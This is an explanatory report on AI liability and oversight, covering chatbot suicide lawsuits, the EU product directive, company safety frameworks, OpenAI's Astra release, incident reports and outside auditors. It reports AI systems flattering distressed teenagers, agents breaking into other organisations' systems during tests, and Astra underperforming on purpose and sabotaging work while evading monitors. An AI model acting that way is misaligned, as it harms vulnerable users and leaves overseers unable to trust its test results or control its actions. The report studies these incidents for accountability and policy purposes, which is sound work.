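California courts also let plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The family in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes this kind of argument about ChatGPT, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Under California's version of the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

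### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Many of her complaints concerned how Character.AI imitated people. Its characters stuttered, said "Uhm", displayed an ellipsis as if they were typing, and often insisted that they were real. Some presented themselves as licensed therapists. Garcia also objected that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent content and lacked reporting mechanisms. Until August 2024 the app was rated suitable for twelve-year-olds.

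In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case go ahead (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the order did not decide whether the design caused the boy's death.

Character Technologies argued that product liability did not apply because its app was a service. Courts had also generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, including in lawsuits that blamed video games for killings. The judge allowed Garcia to bring product claims about the app's design, such as the missing age checks and the human mannerisms, but not about the ideas or expressions within it. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects".

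The line between a product's design and its content is easier to draw for an age check than for a chatbot's personality. In a video game, writers produce the dialogue and engineers build the menus. A chatbot's training shapes both its manner and its words, so a complaint that it flatters a lonely boy is about both its design and what it told him.

The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech, which users have a right to receive. The judge accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model count as speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had raised a similar doubt in an earlier case, asking whether a decision that a platform hands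 to an AI still expresses a human choice. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, argued in a brief that the judge had failed to appreciate the ruling's implications for free speech. A higher court could well side with FIRE. Claims about missing age checks would probably survive such a ruling better than claims about what a character wrote.

Although Google had neither made nor distributed the app, the judge let Garcia pursue a claim against the company as the maker of a component. She alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing services. This may be the most important part of the order for developers who supply models to downstream companies. A company that supplies a sound component can be liable if it substantially helps to build that component into a defective product, but not merely for supplying it.

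The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, giving them 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. No jury therefore decided whether the design was defective, and one trial judge's order does not bind other courts. In May 2026 Google was again asking a court to dismiss a father's lawsuit over his son's suicide, arguing that a chatbot's changing outputs are not suitable targets for product liability, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

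### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was soon discussing suicidal thoughts with it, TechSpot reported. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and blame its memory of earlier conversations, its displays of empathy and its tendency to agree with users. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm while the conversations continued. If so, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not feasibly have detected a crisis.

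OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. It blames Adam's "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as Carrier Management (2025) reported. Edelson has the stronger argument, at least under product law, which generally requires companies to plan for foreseeable misuse. It is easy to foresee that a teenager might tell a sympathetic chatbot about his despair, but harder to determine whether ChatGPT caused Adam's death.

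In February 2026 a California court ordered twelve cases against OpenAI, including *Raine*, to be coordinated in San Francisco. Of the eight cases discussed in the motion that led to the order, five involved deaths and two involved minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The plaintiffs all allege that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, was defective, according to *Case Update* by Tech Justice Law, which represents some of them.

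The litigation was still growing in October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen new complaints in two days, eight of them from state attorneys general. One of the private lawsuits concerned the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026). Texas has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*).

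The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. They cite the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, guardrails that users can easily get around, and models that flatter users and mimic emotion. A state that proves deception generally does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death, which is the hardest part of a case like *Raine*.

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. Although a social media feed differs from a chatbot, the verdict gives plaintiffs in AI cases some encouragement because it shows that jurors will hold a company responsible for how it designs software.

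### What the companies changed

After Garcia sued, Character.AI added messages directing users to a suicide helpline, a separate model for users under 18, and reports for parents. Harrison Dupré noted that the company pointed to such updates when the judge let the case proceed. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

OpenAI announced parental controls about a week after the Raine family sued and introduced them that September. It later began estimating users' ages to apply teenage settings automatically. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

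Several of these changes match what the plaintiffs had asked for, and the timing suggests that the lawsuits influenced them. But the companies were also under other pressure. The Federal Trade Commission opened its inquiry into chatbot companies in September 2025, California enacted its companion-chatbot law a month later, and the press covered the deaths widely. The fact that the companies made these changes also does not show that the changes worked. In theory, deterrence should lead companies to act before the first death, but neither company had made these changes by then.

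American evidence law is meant not to discourage companies from making a product safer after someone is harmed. In federal court, a plaintiff generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that the earlier design was defective, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

### The European directive

The European Union has settled by statute much of what the parties in *Garcia* disputed. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under the 1985 directive.

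Liability under the directive is strict. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it, whether it keeps learning after release, and any special needs of its intended users. Damage includes medically recognised psychological harm, so the directive could help a teenager who survives a crisis. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss, so it would not help an applicant unfairly rejected by screening software.

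The rules on proof may be the most useful part. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A company cannot exclude its liability through terms of service, but the victim's fault may reduce the damages.

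Companies keep some defences. In most cases they can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. According to the directive's preamble, information, such as the contents of e-books, is not a product. Lawyers will probably argue over whether a chatbot's bad advice is faulty software or information, much as they did in Florida. In 2025 the Commission withdrew a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, so national law still governs negligence claims.

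### American proposals

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let victims and attorneys general sue developers over unsafe designs and missing warnings. The Center for Humane Technology takes a similar approach in its 2024 Framework for Incentivizing Responsible AI, which it describes as a light-touch policy built on existing product liability concepts. The Center also wants a statutory duty of care, which would spare families from having to litigate whether one exists. In the Florida case, Character Technologies denied owing Sewell any duty, but the judge found that it did, on the facts alleged, because the company had created a foreseeable risk that it was in a position to control.

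Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their models, but only if the developers publish technical information about those models. This has some logic under a factor Curl and Rozenshtein list for designing a policy, which is giving responsibility to the "least-cost avoider", or whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. A doctor who knows the patient may catch an error that the developer could not have predicted, while a teenager using a model is in no position to do so.

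### When the threat of damages works

The prospect of paying damages leads a company to change a design only if victims can trace the harm to that design, the company can pay, courts can judge the design, and the harm leaves survivors to compensate.

A chatbot company may have every word of a conversation, which is unusually good evidence of what happened. But a transcript cannot show what a troubled teenager would have done without the chatbot. Even noticing the connection can be hard. Sewell's therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. Causation is harder still to establish when another person commits the final act. A woman is suing OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's reply that it could not have known what the gunman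 planned. A person who makes a pathogen might use several models and a library, in which case no single company's product clearly made the difference.

OpenAI and Google can pay damages for individual deaths, but a start-up may not be able to pay for a serious accident. Suppose a company worth $50 million creates a one-in-a-thousand risk of $1 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 million, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $50,000. It would turn down a $200,000 safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent $1 million in expected harm. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap between expected harm and expected payment, as can a lawsuit against a richer partner. Garcia alleged that Google's $2.7 billion deal, in which it rehired the founders of Character Technologies, left the company a shell.

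Courts can judge some design features more easily than others. A jury can understand a missing age check or parental control, and rival products may show that adding one was feasible. The risk-utility test is much harder to apply to a model's training. A change that makes the model less flattering might also make it colder towards people in distress, and engineers would have to test both versions in many conversations to find out. Courts can hear experts on this, but the company may have replaced the model several times before the court rules.

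Liability is weakest against catastrophes, because a pandemic started with a model's help could cost far more than any company owns, and the dead cannot be compensated. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident reveals that a company was running a much larger risk. A court might try this in a case like the July attack on Hugging Face. The court would have to estimate the damage from a disaster that did not happen, and American law usually reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Still, the proposal gives companies a much stronger reason to avoid near misses than ordinary damages do.

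### Leicht's objection

Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* argues that product law cannot make the trade-offs AI requires, because a company cannot escape a liability claim by showing that its system helped many other people. The knowledge and teaching ability that make a model a good tutor may also make it useful to a criminal, and engineers cannot easily remove one use and keep the other. Leicht expects each interest group to press for rules against the harm it sees, while nobody counts the lost benefits. Leicht would rather regulate the inputs to AI, including the companies that build it and access to computing power, and accepts that this means tolerating some preventable harms.

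The objection is overstated when applied to the risk-utility test, which counts the usefulness a safer design would sacrifice. That is why the company in the chatbot example had to include the crisis system but did not have to shut teenagers out. If no feasible change would prevent a system from assisting criminals while keeping it a good tutor, a plaintiff who must show a safer alternative will lose. The objection is stronger against tests based on what consumers expect, including the European one, because they give less explicit weight to benefits.

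Leicht's argument is much stronger against strict liability for every harm, whether or not the product was defective. Suppose a model earns its developer $20 million, gives the public a further $100 million in benefits, and causes $30 million in harm that nobody knows how to prevent. A developer who had to pay for all the harm would lose $10 million and withdraw the model, even though it left society $90 million better off. But most of the chatbot lawsuits concern features that a company could change without withdrawing the product. There is also a plain case for not offsetting avoidable harm against benefits to others, since a surgeon who has saved a hundred patients still owes damages to one injured through carelessness.

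Leicht also thinks that autonomous agents will break the chain of responsibility, because neither users nor developers can predict in detail what they will do. California has partly addressed this with a law that, since January 2026, has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from defending a lawsuit by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the law does not settle who should pay. Courts do not usually require a company to foresee exactly how an accident happens, only the general kind of danger.

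As Leicht argues, product law is poorly suited to harms from gradual social change. If smartphones harmed teenagers' mental health, the cause was their spread through society rather than any single release. Leicht adds that product regulation misses models that a company uses only internally. Negligence law can cover these models, because it applies when a careless experiment injures outsiders, even if no one sold them a product. Iowa's lawsuit against OpenAI already includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

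## Company safety frameworks, incident reports and whistleblowers

Negligence law may cover a careless experiment inside an AI company, but only after it has injured someone. Until then, the safety of an unreleased model depends mainly on the developer's own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Outsiders rely mostly on incident reports and employees who speak up to learn whether a framework is working.

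### How a framework works

In a safety framework, a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach certain levels of capability. These promises are called if-then commitments. The nonprofit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such frameworks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes how the company sets capability thresholds. Staff first identify ways a model could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone make a pathogen. They then set the threshold at the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. A model crosses the threshold for biological weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

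Evaluators then test how close the model is to the threshold. They try to give it the tools and computing power an attacker might use, and they set an earlier alert level so that a model doesn't cross the threshold unnoticed between tests. If the model gets close, engineers add two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft, because anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the other protections. Deployment measures include training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and closing accounts.

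Finally, the company judges the risk that remains and decides whether to release the model. Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. It considers how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access and how often people have attempted such misuse. It also reasons that its own release adds less risk if a similar public model has weaker safeguards. That may be true of each release taken alone, but two companies could each use the other's weak safeguards to justify their own.

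### Three current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follow broadly the same steps but make different promises.

| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 3.1, April 2026 | 2, April 2025 |
| Dangers with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, loss of human control | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
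| Main response | Company safeguards and regular public risk reports | Safeguards and, at critical levels, a safety case | Safeguards before release at "High", and during development too at "Critical" |
| Who decides on release | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate governance function" | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee |

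Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if the company has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with such a model can make that argument and Anthropic's safeguards are worse than theirs. If a competitor is close behind and careless, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

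The companies also disagree about when AI research becomes dangerously automated. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has probably doubled the speed of progress. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, so if models normally improve ninefold a year on a combined measure of computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year.

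OpenAI's Critical threshold includes a fivefold acceleration in AI progress lasting several months. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that seven months at that speed could produce almost three years' worth of progress before the company had to act. It also argues that OpenAI never defines the improvement it means to measure. It proposes that OpenAI halt once its models can complete tasks that take a person two months with a 50% success rate, and that an independent body evaluate whether they have reached that point. Outsiders could check this threshold more easily than OpenAI's, although such long tasks would be expensive to create.

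These thresholds are no longer far off. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. That figure alone does not show that OpenAI has crossed its threshold, because more work does not necessarily speed up progress proportionally.

### How OpenAI released Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every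 use of Astra as an agent.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so researchers built another test from 20 recently disclosed ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate trials run by experts, it broke out of a web browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

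OpenAI had meanwhile trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get round its safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each prompt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker who tried eight would still have about an even chance of getting at least one through. OpenAI therefore added classifiers to detect misuse and monitors that can stop the model as it works. It initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers.

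OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught and sometimes carried out sabotage unnoticed. OpenAI noted that these were adversarial tests and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall.

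The framework clearly affected what OpenAI did, and some of the precautions were expensive. But for release, it required safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and outsiders cannot tell how much risk that allows. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had criticized the 2025 version for this, saying that it generally gives no required level of assurance and so "isn't much of a commitment".

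There is also a dispute about who was left to apply the framework. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, with evidence, that its system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model with extensive knowledge of biology, the main claim might be that its release will not make a novice much more likely to produce a weapon. The developer could support this with claims that the model refuses dangerous requests, that monitors catch people who get round the refusals, and that thieves can't steal the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, so a reviewer can look for the weakest claim. A refusal rate of 91.5 per cent, for example, would support only the claim that the model refuses dangerous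 requests.

Anthropic used to list the controls that each level of capability required, but found fixed lists too rigid for future models. It now prefers to ask what argument a developer should be able to make. This lets engineers adopt better methods as they find them, but makes broken promises harder to identify. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and wants third parties to judge the arguments. Such outside judgement is needed. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2026, it agreed that the risk was probably low but found the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

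Google requires a safety case when a model reaches a critical level, but its own staff review that case. The paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes the stricter security in the framework's latest version as a welcome change, but calls the governance section thin and the external accountability limited.

Safety cases will become harder to trust if models can manipulate the evidence. A developer might argue that a model is safe because it failed a test of its ability to commit sabotage. Astra's ability to underperform undetected weakens that argument, though researchers had to push it to do so. Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, including an analysis of whether the systems have tampered with the results.

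### Incident reports

Evaluators can test only for failures they have thought of. Before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI mainly monitored the internal uses and training runs it considered riskiest. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. After the attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. It also extended monitoring to all such training and all evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol used tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

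The attack also inspired a new test, in which researchers gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and left tempting targets in the surrounding security system. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. This is good evidence that OpenAI reduced one known problem, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack.

Reports from several companies can reveal a shared weakness. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. But the number of such incidents is a poor measure of safety, because a company that monitors more closely will find more of them.

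Companies' promises to report are often cautious. Google "aims" to share information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. This might not cover a near miss that Google believed it had fixed, even though other developers could learn from it.

### Whistleblowers

An employee may know that managers overruled a safety team or cut an evaluation short to meet a launch date. No test of the model would reveal this, and the company may not regard it as an incident.

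SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. An engineer in another department who finds the same evidence does not get SB 53's protection from punishment, although general employment law may help.

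Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to protect them from retaliation. Staff can choose who receives the report, and the options must include a board member if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns, though their other confidentiality duties still apply.

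Whistleblowers also need access to information. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising all regular-clearance staff its fully unredacted risk reports. It now promises them to at least 200 employees, and the rest get versions with minimal redactions. The company cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. That is a reasonable concern, but fewer people will be able to notice if a redaction hides something important.

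Some employees warn the public directly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote on social media that companies were rushing towards a superintelligence that could kill all humans by the end of the decade. TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reported that Coxon then resigned. SB 53 protects reports to officials and within the company, not social media posts. Investigators can check little in a warning this general, although the public can learn something from it about opinion inside the company.

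### Whether companies keep their promises

Companies have fulfilled their voluntary commitments unevenly. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored sixteen companies on promises made in 2023, using publicly disclosed behaviour. On average, the companies earned just over half the available points. They did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero. Some may have had good security that they did not disclose, so the scores partly measure disclosure.

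Companies can also change their commitments to avoid breaking them. OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 the company said it would consider releasing high-risk models with appropriate safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. When it released Astra, OpenAI argued that its own safeguards were sufficient, so it did not rely on the exception for rivals.

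Anthropic made a more fundamental change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to keep its models' risk acceptably low regardless of what other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 had allowed it to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic (2026) described the rewrite as a response to the policy's benefits and shortcomings.

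Smaller revisions are harder to judge. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the three-month interval between comprehensive assessments, saying the old schedule had pushed teams to test often instead of well. In May 2025 it stopped requiring its security standard to cover attacks by sophisticated insiders. But in April 2026 it strengthened the policy by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, request outside reviews of risk reports. Anthropic publishes a log of these changes, which makes them easier to criticise.

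*LAAF*, which describes the committee with no recorded effect on a release, reviewed 122 studies of accountability in language-model applications. It found that researchers had argued for most mechanisms without measuring whether they worked. Many of the studies also called for human oversight without specifying who reviews what, on what evidence, and with what power to overrule others. Google's reference to an "appropriate governance function" omits the same details. A published record of releases that reviewers delayed, changed or stopped would be more informative than a description of the committee.

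### The competition argument

A developer that pays for safety alone may lose business to less careful rivals. Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies are deciding whether to delay a model for safety work. Each company's delay saves both companies $1 billion apiece in expected losses from accidents, but a company that delays alone loses $2 billion in business to the other. If both delay, each is $2 billion better off than if neither does. But each company is $1 billion better off not delaying, whatever its rival does. So neither delays, although both would benefit from a law that required them both to do so.

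Anthropic used this kind of argument to justify its rewrite. It wrote that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the poorest safeguards would determine how fast the industry moved, and more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Companies cannot use this argument to excuse every missing safeguard. If delaying alone cost only $500 million in business, each company in the example would do it without a law. OpenAI accepted its two-week pause and monitoring that uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. The argument is stronger for more burdensome measures. For models that can fully automate AI research, Google recommends security meant to withstand very capable attackers, but insists that the whole frontier industry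 must adopt it.

A company can also exaggerate its rivals' carelessness. Anthropic tries to limit this by requiring approval from its board and Trust when comparisons with competitors play a major role in a decision to proceed. In some of those cases, it must also publish an analysis of the competition. These checks are useful, but they take place inside the company that wants to release the model.

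### Calls for a slowdown and for legislation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow frontier AI development because of safety concerns. OpenAI and xAI backed the proposal, according to White's *AI safeguards debate marches on for US policymakers, AI developers*. The same month, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported California bills, including one on independent safety assessments.

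The case for new rules doesn't depend on predictions of extinction. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, and OpenAI probably had no duty under California's new law to report it. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, dismissed the idea that AI would soon end civilisation as a "hoax". He said existing rules already hold companies responsible for harmful tools, and that any new ones should make sense. He is right that existing law covers many harms, as the chatbot lawsuits show.

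Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called it naive to expect China to copy American restraint. This is the competition argument applied to countries, and an American law alone cannot solve that problem. The argument is a stronger objection to a long pause than to requirements for monitoring and incident reports, which slow developers down much less. Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, wants to pause the most advanced development while the government sets up a safety agency, and to pursue diplomacy to end the race.

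Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, argued that no company could safely build artificial general intelligence without government intervention, according to TechTarget. A law that covered only public releases would miss the risks of developing and testing models internally, which OpenAI acknowledged in August grow as the models become more capable. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and it said that meeting its new security standards had delayed frontier research at great cost. Anthropic expects the risk of sabotage to apply first to AI systems used extensively inside major AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about their safety.

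Anthropic's policy covers some models that the company never releases. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models it has already analysed publicly. But Anthropic makes that determination itself, so the 30 days don't start until it decides that a model meets this threshold.

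## Outside auditors and embedded assessors

In outside verification, people who do not work for a company check its safety claims. They may examine the company's procedures, the model it trained or the product people use, but a good result for one is weak evidence about the other two.

### Three things to audit

This separation comes from *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). Most earlier AI audits dealt with a single application, such as recruitment software, which an auditor could test against the requirements of its field. That approach did not suit general-purpose language models, which are used in many fields.

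Mökander and colleagues therefore proposed three linked audits. A governance audit examines how the developer is run, a model audit tests the model after its initial training but before release, and an application audit tests a product built on it. The results of each audit inform the others. For instance, if a model audit found that a model tended to agree with whatever users told it, the auditors of a companion chatbot built on that model would know to check for the same tendency.

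For the person asking about pathogens, governance auditors would check whether the company ran the biology tests it had promised. Model auditors would repeat those tests, and application auditors would try to get past the product's filters. For the teenager in distress, the application audit matters most, because a chatbot's behaviour after three months of nightly conversations depends partly on its memory and age settings, which a test of the model alone would miss.

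Developers took up model audits first. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release, and outside groups tested GPT-5 for abilities such as planning laboratory work and evading oversight. Examinations of whole companies came later. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. It looked for risks from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

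The 2023 proposal left open who should carry out audits and how to make companies act on the results. Most of the current argument is about these two questions.

### What an auditor needs

Auditors need access to evidence, independence from the company, the skill to interpret what they find, and freedom to publish it.

An auditor needs search tools and a way to learn which records exist, as well as the files themselves. In July 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. If each incident appeared in only one transcript, an auditor who read 1,000 at random would have had about a 2 per cent chance of seeing any of them.

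Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff gathering material for METR noticed that the company's own search had missed some transcripts, and then found a fourth incident. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside assessor evidently made the company more careful, but METR still relied on Anthropic to hand over the right records.

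Outside help can also create danger. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet.

Auditors can lose their independence through friendship as well as money. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants generally cannot audit people they have lived with or dated, and Gyges argues that similar rules would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic.

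People also move between the two organisations. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, announced plans to join METR, and explained the decision in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026). Someone who has worked on a company's safety team knows where its tests are weak, so barring all such people would make audits worse. A sensible rule might instead bar them from assessing their former team for a year or two.

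Skilled auditors can catch errors that others would accept. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. The sample was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

Even an expert who runs a test correctly can get a misleading result. Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test.

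An auditor who cannot publish findings can only try to persuade the company. Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, such as a working method of attack, but if they control what is published, they can also hide embarrassing evidence.

### METR at Anthropic

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). They received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

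Anthropic compared the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison holds for access, but bank examiners have legal authority, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report. The work began under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report and ran no new tests. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions after receiving its comments.

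The section under review concerned the risk of Anthropic's models sabotaging work or otherwise acting against people's interests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models probably cannot do much in secret, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. It concedes that the models may be better at acting covertly or recognising tests than the company believes.

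Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A judgment based on limited capability becomes less reliable as models improve, so it needs new evidence before it is applied to the next generation.

The reviewers could not rule out misalignment itself, and they were not confident that the methods in the risk report would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this, which is a strong argument for letting outsiders see the private version.

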